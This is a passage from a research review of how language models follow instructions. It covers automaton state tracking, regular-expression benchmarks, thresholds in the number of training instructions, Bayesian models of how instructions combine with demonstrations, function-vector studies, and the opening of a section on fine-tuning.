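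Writing down the current state also changes which automata are difficult. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) listed an automaton's rules in the prompt and had models run it one step per turn, reporting the new state each time. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only about half the time with two states and 40 possible actions, but every time with 40 states and two actions. Both automata have 80 rules, and Samiei and colleagues think the hard part was finding the right rule among 40 similar ones for the same state. When models had to take two steps in one turn, accuracy collapsed, but it largely recovered if they could reason in writing first. Having many states may therefore be a problem mainly for models that must track the current state internally.

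*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) provides similar evidence about long histories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls to simple tools, carrying four numbers from call to call. Even 99 per cent accuracy per step would give a correct result only 14 per cent of the time. With one provider, the model succeeded in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, but another 71 runs produced none. Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context.

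### Imprecise wording and multiple steps

RegSet gives less support to the conjecture about imprecise instructions. Finlayson and colleagues base it on the effect of large sets, but an expression that matches thousands of strings can still specify exactly which ones. Ambiguity is closer to what people usually mean by imprecision, and it was a poor predictor of difficulty.

Hahn and Han (2026), in *Query4Regex*, tested wording more directly. They asked models to modify and combine regular expressions, describing the same operations either in English, with phrases such as "the result", or in a formal notation. With five examples in the prompt, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning produced a correct expression 17.4 per cent of the time from English and 29.2 per cent from the notation. But Gemma 3 27B did slightly worse with the notation (20.2 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent from English).

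The number of operations had a larger effect. Phi-4-reasoning's score with the formal notation fell from 35.3 per cent for one operation to 12.9 per cent for three. These scores are low partly because more than half of its answers were not valid expressions. Accuracy among the valid answers still fell from 70.8 to 38.8 per cent, so invalid syntax does not fully explain the drop.

### Later models

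The RegSet scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 could only guess, but by 2025 some models could solve harder problems about regular expressions without fine-tuning. Jin, Hahn and Han (*RegexPSPACE*, 2025) asked models whether two expressions match exactly the same strings. The small open model gpt-oss-20b was right 85 to 88 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *Is Reuse All You Need?* (2025) tested the reverse task of writing an expression, and reports that OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 97 per cent accuracy when the expression had to match whole strings.

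Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more complex instructions in *RELIC*. They credit Finlayson and colleagues with first proposing this kind of task as a formal counterpart of instruction following, but replaced the regular expression with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4 per cent, but every model fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules. On longer strings, the GPT-4.1 models increasingly guessed instead of applying the rules. Fine-tuning two small Gemma models on correct answers made no significant difference, whereas ByT5 had learned a good deal from such training on regular expressions.

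Models seem to have more trouble applying rules than understanding them. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, gave 12 models questions that often required tracing an automaton step by step. The best score on the questions about regular languages was 41.7 per cent, but an answer counted only if every part was right. When another model graded the errors, it generally rated the models' grasp of the terminology above their application of the rules.

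All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The tasks also differ too much from RegSet to compare scores directly.

Some of the newer results also lack the kind of control that Finlayson and colleagues used for sub-expressions. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on constructing automata. The models solved 84 to 90 per cent of published textbook-style problems but only 21 to 59 per cent of new ones, and the paper attributes the success on published problems mainly to memorisation. But the new problems also combined more constraints or used deeply nested expressions, and 41 per cent of them were in the hardest category. Measuring how much of the drop comes from novelty would require comparing old and new problems of equal complexity.

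## How many and how varied the training instructions must be

Finlayson and colleagues varied the kind of expression in their training set but kept the number of expressions at 1,000. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) varied the number of instructions in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, and extended this in two more papers that year, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *ONLY-IF*. A small transformer trained from scratch could not follow new instructions at all until it had been trained on several hundred different ones, however many examples of each the training set included.

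### One find-and-replace step

Each instruction is a rule x → y, meaning that the model must replace the first occurrence of the string x in the input with y. For example, applying iss → art to "mississippi" gives "martissippi", with the second "iss" unchanged. The model receives x, y and the input, with a separator between them, and writes out the whole new string letter by letter.

The task comes from Markov algorithms, a model of computation from the 1950s. A Markov algorithm is an ordered list of rules that each replace one string with another. At each step it applies the first rule that has a match, until no rule applies or it reaches a special stopping rule. For example, the single rule ba → ab puts a string of a's and b's into alphabetical order, so "bba" becomes "bab" and then "abb". With more rules and a few extra symbols, a Markov algorithm can compute anything a computer can.

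Zhang and colleagues keep only one step of this process. Their model never has to choose a rule from a list, repeat the step or decide when to stop, so its success shows little about whether it could run a whole algorithm. As they point out, that would also depend on how reliable it is over many rewrites.

Every rule also requires the same operation with different strings, whereas a new regular expression may need a new automaton. As with SCAN, one could treat the whole dataset as a single task, "find and replace", with x, y and the text as its inputs, so that an unseen rule is a new input rather than a new task. On either reading, the experiment measures how many rules a model must be trained on before it can apply an unseen one.

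### From 300 rules to 1,000

The model has the GPT-2 design, with six layers and hidden states of 256 numbers. Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at one million examples, so each rule would have 10,000 inputs if there were 100 rules, but only ten if there were 100,000. They then tested the model on 100,000 examples whose rules were absent from training.

Models never generalised when trained on fewer than 300 rules and always did when trained on 1,000 or more, even if each rule appeared in only a handful of examples. The change in between was abrupt. Zhang and colleagues put it at about 400 rules in some places and treat 500 as the minimum in others, so the range is more reliable than any single figure.

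Even 1,000 rules are a tiny sample, because the patterns in this experiment were 20 letters long and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible patterns of that length. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure (2025)* gives a reason why a small sample can be enough. If each task consists of T steps with D options at each step, there are D^T tasks, but training on roughly D of them can suffice in theory because the tasks share parts. But the shared parts of a rewriting rule are letters in positions, and a model sees nearly all of these well before the threshold. With random patterns, 100 rules would already cover about 98 per cent of the 520 combinations of letter and position, so the model needs more than exposure to every letter in every position.

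Zhang and colleagues also included examples in which the rule does not apply to the input. The string "canada" contains no "iss", for example, so the right output is "canada". Such cases made up between 10 and 50 per cent of the training examples, and their share had little effect on the threshold, which was again about 400 rules. Below that threshold, the models copied the input every time, which was correct only when the rule did not apply. This would have looked like partial success if the two cases had not been scored separately. The models had learned a copying procedure that worked on unfamiliar strings, but they could not yet use a new rule.

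The threshold also depended on the inputs. In another experiment, each training input contained a fixed number of matches for its rule, while test inputs contained from one to 20. The table gives the percentage accuracy on unseen rules.

| Matches in each training input | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 84 |
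| 20 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 94 |

Mixing the inputs raised accuracy from almost nothing to 62 per cent when there were 500 rules, but did not help when there were 200. Varied inputs can therefore make up for a moderate shortage of rules but not a severe one.

In real training data a few instructions usually supply most of the examples, so Zhang and colleagues tried uneven distributions too. These did little harm with 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000 rules accuracy fell sharply once the distribution became uneven enough. They argue that rules with less than 0.1 per cent of the examples hardly count, which leaves the model with fewer than 500 effective rules. But 0.1 per cent of a million is 1,000 examples, and models in the main experiment generalised from rules with far fewer, so rarity alone can't be the problem. The dominance of the common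 rules may matter more, and a long enough list of rare rules may offset it.

### More rules of one kind

All these rules came from random strings of letters. Zhang and colleagues next restricted both sides of each rule to one of three kinds of pattern:

| Kind | Example | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | aaabbbccc | Each letter appears three times in a row |
| Periodic | abcabc | A block appears twice |
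| Mirrored | abccbaabc | A block alternates with its reverse, three times in all |

A higher number of repetitions, k, makes the pattern more restricted. Models were trained on rules with k between 3 and 6 and tested on rules with a lower k.

A model trained on one kind of rule could follow unseen rules of the same kind and the same k, but its accuracy at lower k was always zero. Adding more rules of that kind did not help, and neither did combining repeated and periodic patterns. When the training set mixed all three kinds, models generalised to lower k and to unrestricted patterns, although 500 rules were too few and 5,000 gave high accuracy. Higher values of k in training made generalisation harder.

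The single-kind models had plenty of different patterns to learn from. Patterns in this experiment were 60 letters long, so even at k = 6 a repeated pattern has ten free letters, which allows more than 100 trillion patterns. But patterns of a single kind vary little in form. In aaabbbccc, for example, a model can read one letter from each group of three and ignore the rest, a shortcut that fails when neighbouring letters differ. No single shortcut works for all three kinds, so training on a mixture may favour reading every letter. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why two kinds were not enough. Zhang and colleagues report only one of the three possible pairs, so the result may be due to the mirrored patterns rather than the number of kinds.

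Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separate the number of training tasks from their breadth more cleanly. Their transformers saw worked examples of a linear function and had to predict the next output. Each function corresponds to a direction in space, so the researchers could set both how many functions a model trained on and how far these spread from a central direction. Models trained on too few functions failed on new ones, even within the training region. Models trained on many functions from a narrow region handled new ones inside that region but not outside it, much like the models trained on a single kind of pattern. When the many functions spread up to about 120 degrees from the centre, models did equally well in every direction, including those they had never seen. That angle was the same for models of two,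 three and ten layers, but noise in the examples raised it to about 135 degrees.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for a simplified transformer. If some training functions vary along directions 1 and 2, and others along 1 and 3, the model can handle functions that combine all three directions, although it never trained on any. It makes errors on functions that involve a fourth direction. Mixing different kinds of restricted patterns may help in a similar way, by covering more than any one kind does. The analogy is loose, however, because letter patterns have no obvious directions.

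### Algebra rules in a pretrained model

Pretrained models can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether variety matters for them too on harder tasks. In one, Llama-2-7B had to replace a word and encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. For example, replacing "cat" with "dog" under a shift of one puts "eph" in the sentence. With few rules in its fine-tuning data, the model solved only the cases where the word was absent, as the small models did below their threshold. With more rules, it also learned to solve the cases where the word was present.

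Their main experiment with a pretrained model used algebra. The instruction is an identity such as

a² − b² = (a + b) × (a − b)

and the model has to find a part of a longer expression that fits the left side. Given ((2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)²)³ + (log(5t) − cos 4k), it must recognise that a stands for 2x + 5 and b for 3y − 6, rewrite the difference of squares, and leave everything else alone. This is harder than matching a fixed string, because the letters of the rule need not appear in the input at all.

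Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 examples and varied the number of identities. More identities gave higher accuracy on unseen ones, even though the model saw fewer examples of each. The original model did poorly, with or without worked examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning clearly helped. But as with FLAN, the "unseen" identities may have appeared in the model's earlier training, so part of the improvement may come from learning to apply familiar algebra in this format.

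They also looked at a model that has to specialise. It was trained on a chosen set of identities with simple expressions in place of a and b, then tested on the same identities with more deeply nested expressions. The total number of training examples was fixed, so adding examples of other identities meant removing specialised ones. As the share of other identities grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell. At a given share, a wider range of other identities gave higher accuracy. Some variety seems to make the model rely less on the simple expressions it was trained on, but too much leaves too few examples of the identities in the test. Zhang and colleagues report a similar peak when they mixed general instructions into training data for writing code.

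### Why there might be a threshold

The figures 300 and 1,000 are specific to this model, alphabet and training budget. Zhang and colleagues measured the models' outputs and acknowledge that they have no theory to explain them. The model is unlikely to have learned a general procedure because it ran out of room to memorise rules, although that would be the simplest explanation. A rule with 20 random letters on each side takes about 188 bits to store, so 1,000 rules take about 188,000 bits, while a model of this size has roughly 4.7 million parameters.

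Gibson and colleagues instead attribute their threshold of about 94 Markov chains to whether the model learns a general method before it memorises the chains. The general method was an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and uses whatever came next. It took about the same time to form however many chains there were, while memorising took longer as their number grew, so above the threshold the induction head formed first. When the researchers slowed the induction head's learning without changing the model's design, the threshold roughly doubled, which a pure limit on memory would not predict.

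A model that learns a general method may not keep it. When trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' models learned to generalise and later went back to memorising. There is less reason to expect this in string rewriting. Memorising helps with Markov chains because a model that knows them can identify the right one from a short sequence and predict better than a model that has to estimate the probabilities as it goes. A rewriting rule is stated in full, so a general procedure already gives the exact answer and memorising cannot improve on it.

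*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes similar thresholds as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. One of its datasets consists of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of colours. An ideal memoriser works out which of the training urns it is seeing, while an ideal generaliser estimates the mix from the draws alone. The researchers modelled a transformer's outputs as a weighted average of the two, and a formula with three fitted parameters predicted those outputs almost perfectly across different numbers of urns and lengths of training. Each added urn makes the memoriser more complex but not the generaliser, so having more urns favours generalising.

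For rewriting, this would mean that a list of 1,000 rules is long, but "find x and write y" is equally short for any number of rules. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a race between learning the list and learning the general procedure. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to slow the learning of the general procedure, as Gibson and colleagues did, and see whether the threshold moves even though neither solution has become more complex.

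Either explanation applies only when one procedure covers all the rules. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained transformers on number sequences in which an arbitrary tag identifies the formula for the next number, such as "add the last two, modulo 127". A two-layer model learned 10 formulas, but learning 20 took four layers. A model can't work out a formula from its tag, so each new tag is one more thing to remember, as with Wu and Varshney's instructions.

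### Memorised rules or a general procedure

Success on unseen rules shows that models above the threshold have done more than memorise, but not what they do instead or what the models below the threshold had learned. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers (2026)* warns that many apparent successes on unseen combinations may be artefacts of how researchers built the test. For example, the models trained on repeated patterns would seem to have learned find-and-replace if they were tested only on unseen rules of the same kind.

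A model that had memorised the rules would need to read only enough of the instruction to identify the rule. The first three letters would distinguish nearly all of 300 random rules, and the model could recall the rest of the rule from its parameters. A general procedure has to use every letter of the instruction. It copies the input up to the match, then y from the instruction, then the input after the match.

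Changing one letter in a familiar rule can show whether a model has learned a general procedure or memorised the rule. If a model trained on iss → art is given iss → ark and the word "mississippi", a general procedure gives "markissippi", while a memorised rule still gives "martissippi". A similar change would expose the shortcut for repeated patterns. If y in a rule x → y is aaabbbccd, a model that uses only the first letter of each group of three will write aaabbbccc.

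*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this type of test on a simpler copying task. A special token appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, the answer was always at the exact middle of the sequence, so a model could find it by position alone. The researchers then moved the first special token so that the middle token was no longer the answer. Models trained on sequences of similar length tended to choose the middle token anyway. Models trained on more varied lengths were more likely to choose correctly, and the attention weights of a one-layer model showed the same change from position to content. A standard three-layer model also made this change, though less sharply.

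*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen (2026)* describes a stricter test, in which a two-layer transformer learned to update a row of binary cells where each cell's next value depends on its neighbourhood. The training data left out one entry of the rule, chosen so that guessing from similar cases would provably fail. The model still recovered the entry, with up to 100 per cent accuracy, and its weights contained an exact version of the logical operation it needed. Transformers can therefore learn a real computation from incomplete examples, though this doesn't show that the rewriting models did.

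Activation patching would be a natural next step for rewriting models. A researcher could replace the hidden state at one letter of y with the state for a different letter. If the model copies y from the instruction, only the corresponding letter of the output should change, even for rules the model has never seen. The test would be most informative near the threshold, with many training runs that differ only in their random starting point. At 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues' runs either developed the induction head early or never did. If rewriting models behave the same way, an average accuracy of 50 per cent at 400 rules could mean that half the runs had learned the whole procedure and the other half none of it.

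## How instructions and worked examples combine

Many prompts contain demonstrations, or worked examples of the task, as well as an instruction. "Map a country to its capital" and "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago" specify the same task in different ways, and a prompt can use both. Researchers often describe the combination with Bayes' rule, treating everything in the prompt as evidence about a hidden task t:

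P(t | prompt) ∝ P(t) × P(instruction | t) × P(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × P(x_N, y_N | t)

The first factor is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in training. The second is how likely this instruction is when t is the intended task, and each remaining factor is how well one demonstration fits t. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 over all tasks gives the posterior. An ideal predictor would average each task's answer, weighted by the posterior. This is the latent-task model ("latent" means hidden). It describes what a model should output but doesn't specify how the model computes it.

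### When examples outvote an instruction

Suppose a prompt's instruction is "multiply" but its demonstrations show addition, and the two tasks have equal priors. In this invented example, the instruction favours multiplication by 100 to 1, and each demonstration favours addition by 4 to 1. The table gives the odds for addition, so a value above 1 means addition is more likely.

| Demonstrations | One misleading instruction | A fresh misleading instruction beside each demonstration |
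|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.000064 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 0.0000026 |

Suppose each demonstration favours addition by 4 to 1 and a misleading instruction favours multiplication by 100 to 1. If the instruction appears only once, addition becomes more likely than multiplication at the fourth demonstration, with a probability of 72 per cent. If a new misleading instruction accompanies each demonstration, every pair multiplies the odds of addition by 4/100, so adding demonstrations makes the prediction worse. If each of those instructions favoured multiplication by only 2 to 1, every pair would favour addition by 2 to 1, and addition would eventually become more likely.

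This assumes the instructions are independent. If someone wrote "multiply" once and a program pasted it beside every example, the copies add no information, so the instruction should count only once.

Some demonstrations are also stronger evidence than others. "2, 2 → 4" fits both addition and multiplication, so it doesn't help distinguish them, while "2, 3 → 5" is strong evidence for addition.

### Instructions that training never paired with the task

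Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, turn this reasoning into theorems. They call an instruction supported if training paired it with the intended task with nonzero probability, and unsupported otherwise. An unsupported instruction can consist of familiar words. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", but a model trained on the word in coding, where it means "undo", may never have been trained on it as a request to draft a reply.

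They also distinguish prompts with a single instruction, with the same one repeated beside every demonstration, and with a different one beside each. For supported instructions in all three placements, they prove that with enough demonstrations

|M(y) − P(y | x, t\*)| ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

Here M(y) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y, and P(y | x, t\*) is its probability under the right task t\*. The rate α depends on the competing task that is hardest to rule out. The term β contains everything that does not grow with N, including the prior and the effect of a shared instruction, and ε accounts for the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. The proof assumes a finite list of tasks that includes the right one, and independent demonstrations that distinguish the tasks on average.

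Bayes' rule cannot identify the right task t\* from an unsupported instruction, because P(instruction | t\*) = 0 makes the whole product zero for that task, however many demonstrations follow. To avoid this, Tong and colleagues represent instructions as vectors and assume that the log-ratio log[P(instruction | t) / P(instruction | t\*)] extends smoothly along a straight line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one, where it has a finite value. A transformer gives finite scores to any input, so they can show that such an extension exists, but they acknowledge that the training data do not determine its value.

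If the penalty is assumed to be finite, the exponential bound for a single or repeated instruction follows much as in the first column of the illustration, so the result depends mostly on that assumption. When each demonstration has its own unsupported instruction, the penalties add up, and Tong and colleagues can guarantee convergence only if the evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the total penalty.

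How well the theorem applies to a real model depends on ε. Tong and colleagues measured the gap between model and ideal in small transformers trained on three arithmetic tasks. For an unfamiliar instruction very close to a supported one, the largest error in any answer's probability averaged 0.125 with one demonstration and 0.099 with 64. For an instruction much further away (four times the typical distance between supported instructions), the average was 0.525 with one demonstration and 0.562 with 64. An error that large could easily change the model's answer, so the theorem guarantees little for instructions unlike any in training.

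### Copies and independent instructions

A model's training data may affect whether it treats copies of an instruction as one piece of evidence. To test this, Tong and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to add, subtract or multiply modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Every demonstration was (0, 0) → 0, which fits all three tasks, so only the instructions could identify the right one. The instructions were short vectors rather than text. Each favoured one task and contained numbers marking it as one of 64 interchangeable versions. A prompt had N instruction slots filled with K distinct instructions, each appearing N/K times.

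Some models trained on prompts with one instruction copied into every slot, some on prompts with an independent draw for each slot, and some on prompts with varying K. The researchers then switched the instructions from favouring addition to favouring subtraction, and measured how far the model's log-odds moved towards the subtraction answer. They fitted the shift as a + b_N N + b_K K, where b_K is the effect of one more distinct instruction:

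| Training prompts | b_K | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction, copied | 0.00003 | −0.000002 to 0.00006 |
| Varying K | 0.00033 | 0.00021 to 0.00045 |
| Independent draws | 0.00123 | 0.00096 to 0.00152 |

The number of slots, N, had no detectable effect in any group. Extra copies of an instruction therefore made no difference, and extra distinct instructions had an effect only in models that had seen independent instructions in training. How much evidence a prompt provides can depend on how the model was trained.

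However, the effects are tiny. A single instruction favours its task by a log-likelihood ratio of log(0.65/0.175) ≈ 1.31, so an ideal predictor's log-odds should move by more than 1 for every distinct instruction. That is about 4,000 times the fitted effect for the models trained with varying K. A straight line fitted up to K = 64 could hide a steeper rise at the start. Even so, the result shows that the models distinguish copies from independent instructions, but it doesn't show that they give each the right weight.

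Similar models were also slow to learn from demonstrations. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues varied the share of demonstrations that could distinguish the three tasks. When every demonstration could, an ideal predictor assigned a probability of 0.0003 to the wrong tasks after four demonstrations, while the trained transformers' error was 0.18. The transformers did improve faster when more of the demonstrations were informative, as the theory predicts.

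### Informative and misleading examples in larger models

The larger models in the study were two versions of Qwen3, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. In one task the models had to name the sport associated with a country, and in the other a person linked to a company, such as its founder. The researchers compared demonstrations that fit several rules with demonstrations that fit only one. The table gives percentage accuracy, first with two demonstrations and then with eight.

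| Task and model | Ambiguous demonstrations | Identifying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30B | 12.2 → 16.4 | 17.6 → 55.9 |
| Sports, 235B | 26.5 → 20.2 | 42.1 → 60.2 |
| People, 30B | 73.5 → 82.0 | 90.8 → 99.0 |
| People, 235B | 71.3 → 64.8 | 94.0 → 84.5 |

Identifying demonstrations worked better in every comparison, and for sports the advantage grew with their number. But on the people task, the 235B model became less accurate with more demonstrations of either kind. This drop in accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only sufficiently large N, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

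Tong and colleagues tested misleading instructions by showing the same models up to 50 additions written with the wrong symbol. The models' confidence in the right digits recovered with more demonstrations when every one used "×", but stayed low and unstable when the symbol varied between "×", "/" and "−". This matches the difference between the two columns of the illustration. The evidence is limited because the researchers used one fixed query, reported the results only as graphs, and could not check whether the models' training data had paired these symbols with addition.

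### How many examples an instruction is worth

A simpler way to avoid the zero in Bayes' rule is to assume that any instruction might be a mistake unrelated to the task, which gives it a nonzero probability under every task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) builds this assumption into its model. It measures the value of a task description as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount.

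In the main setting, a task is a list of d hidden weights, and the output is a weighted sum of d random inputs plus noise. The description is a guess at the weights with precision c, the inverse of its variance. If the guess is certain to be about the right task, and little else is known about that task, the description is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations. For example, it is worth about 106 demonstrations when c = 100 and d = 5.

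If there is a 10 per cent chance that the description belongs to another task, its value falls to about 4.7 demonstrations, and making it more precise hardly helps. An ideal predictor cannot tell whether the description is the right one, so it multiplies the guess by 0.9, which leaves an error that greater precision cannot remove. Demonstrations reduce the need for an instruction, but they can also make it more valuable by showing whether to trust it. After 100 demonstrations, the same description is worth a further 83.5 demonstrations.

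Small transformers trained on this problem came close to the ideal when the test data resembled their training data. But networks trained on data in which 10 per cent of descriptions were wrong multiplied the guess by about 0.88 even when every test description was right, so they got only 60 per cent of the possible benefit. They had learned a multiplier that suited the general reliability of descriptions in training, and without demonstrations the input contained no evidence that the test descriptions were more reliable.

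Nguyen and colleagues gave pretrained models a simpler problem, which was to estimate an average from a list of numbers and a one-sentence description of roughly where it lay. The most precise description was worth 34.6 demonstrations to an ideal predictor. Without written reasoning, no model got a third of that value. With reasoning, four of the six models had nearly the ideal error, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt added that the description had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, its ideal value fell to 5.0 demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched that value with reasoning but reached only about 1 without it. The prompts stated every probability as a number, so the models could work out the answer in writing. Ordinary instructions don't include such figures, so these results are weaker evidence of how models weigh them.

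The simple product rule also treats the fiftieth demonstration as equal to the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a better fit with

log-odds = b + γN^k, where k is below 1

Here b is the model's initial preference, and the evidence from N demonstrations grows more slowly than N. One of their tests used sentences about finance with the sentiment labels switched, so that the usual meaning of "positive" conflicted with the demonstrations. The formula also predicted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour well there, although its parameters were fitted to the model's responses. If k were 0.5 in the addition example, the evidence would outweigh the initial preference at the twelfth demonstration instead of the fourth.

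### Function vectors from instructions and from examples

All these studies compare a model's outputs with a formula. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked inside models to see whether instructions and demonstrations produce the same internal representation of a task. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced for demonstrations. A function vector comes from a few attention heads and makes a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. To extract one from instructions, Davidson and colleagues followed these steps:

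1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt". Record each attention head's output at the last token, and average it over the prompts to get ā.
2. Make uninformative prompts p̃ by replacing the instruction with unrelated text, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.
3. Run the model on p̃, replace one head's output a with ā, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises:

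   effect(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

4. Choose the 20 heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

For example, if the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.05 after the unrelated text and 0.09 with one head replaced, that head's effect is 0.04. The procedure for demonstrations is the same, except that the uninformative prompts contain the original examples with their answers shuffled.

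Davidson and colleagues did this for 50 simple datasets. They then gave each model the query without an instruction or demonstrations, and added the instruction function vector about a third of the way through the layers. Accuracy rose from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models.

However, the two kinds of prompt mostly relied on different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, only seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average, so an overlap of four is small but well above chance.

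Some of the difference may come from the method. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer required, but a passage from Wikipedia shows neither, so a head that supplies this information could score well for instructions and badly for demonstrations. Choosing exactly 20 heads also exaggerates small differences in rank, especially for instructions, whose effects were weaker and more spread out.

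To compare the two sets of heads more directly, Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the heads they had found with instructions, using those heads' outputs on demonstrations. They then did the reverse, using the demonstration heads' outputs on instructions. Both kinds of vector did worse than ordinary function vectors, but the first usually lost less accuracy. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in processing demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

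Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention rather than from different information.

### Separate heads and a single posterior

Davidson and colleagues conclude that function vectors do not reveal a common task representation, but note that they cannot rule one out. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for one by translating the output of each attention head into the words it most favours. They found heads that name the task, such as one that produces "opposite" when the task is to give antonyms. On average, instructions and demonstrations shared 73 per cent of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Strengthening them recovered between 10 and 90 per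 cent of task performance, depending on the task.

The 73 per cent is not directly comparable with Davidson and colleagues' four heads out of 20. Yang and colleagues counted a head if a task word was among its ten most favoured words in at least 10 per cent of prompts. They used the same word list for instructions and demonstrations, which makes overlap more likely. The two studies also measured different kinds of head, so both results can be right. (*Patches of Nonlinearity* describes yet another task representation, instruction vectors.)

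Nor do separate heads contradict the latent-task model. Taking logarithms turns its product into a sum:

log P(t | prompt) = log P(t) + log P(instruction | t) + Σ log P(xₙ, yₙ | t) + constant

One set of heads could add the instruction's contribution to the residual stream, another could add the demonstrations' contribution, and later layers could use the total. The outputs would follow Bayes' rule even if the two sets shared no heads. Finding shared heads would not show that a model weighs the evidence correctly, either.

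A better test would give the model conflicting evidence. A researcher could add an instruction vector for one task and a demonstration vector for another, and vary their strengths. If both feed into the same comparison between tasks, strengthening either vector should gradually shift the answer towards its task. Yang and colleagues report something similar with an ambiguous prompt. They asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, after the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea". The second example could mean either the maker or the country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Compared with clear examples, ambiguous ones like this weakened the heads for naming the maker and strengthened those for naming the country.

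Yan and colleagues show more precisely how a network can represent a posterior. After a long sequence, the hidden state in their small transformers contained the offset θ for a single task. Partway through, it contained a weighted average of the tasks' offsets, Σ βₖθₖ, and the weights βₖ closely tracked the posterior probabilities of the tasks. When the researchers substituted other weights, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. For Markov chains, the divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95, but the researchers did not intervene on this weight. None of these experiments paired an instruction with conflicting demonstrations, so they do not show whether both kinds of evidence would change the same weights.

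## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, whereas demonstrations in a prompt can change its answer without changing them. Fine-tuning usually uses far less data than the original training and a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A model that does something new after fine-tuning may have gained a new ability or begun to use an old one more widely. If it stops doing something, it may have lost the ability or only stopped using it.

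An ability that a model stops using after fine-tuning could come back. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites evidence that fine-tuning makes mainly shallow changes, and warns that training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore be easy to undo. Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary pretrained model could do before fine-tuning, so researchers use synthetic setups, where they choose the abilities the model starts with, to check whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only leaves it unused.

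### Models that can already count

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave models a known ability in two ways. One was to use Tracr, which converts a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. Their main program counts the a's in a string, and the resulting model does this by attending to the a's.

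The other way was to train a six-layer model of about 3 million parameters from scratch. The training strings came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, in which the rule applied at each step is random. Tokens before each string specified the task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions. The researchers could set how often the model had to count each letter during pretraining. In one setting, 99.9 per cent of the counting examples were about a and 0.1 per cent were about b. They then fine-tuned the models to count b.

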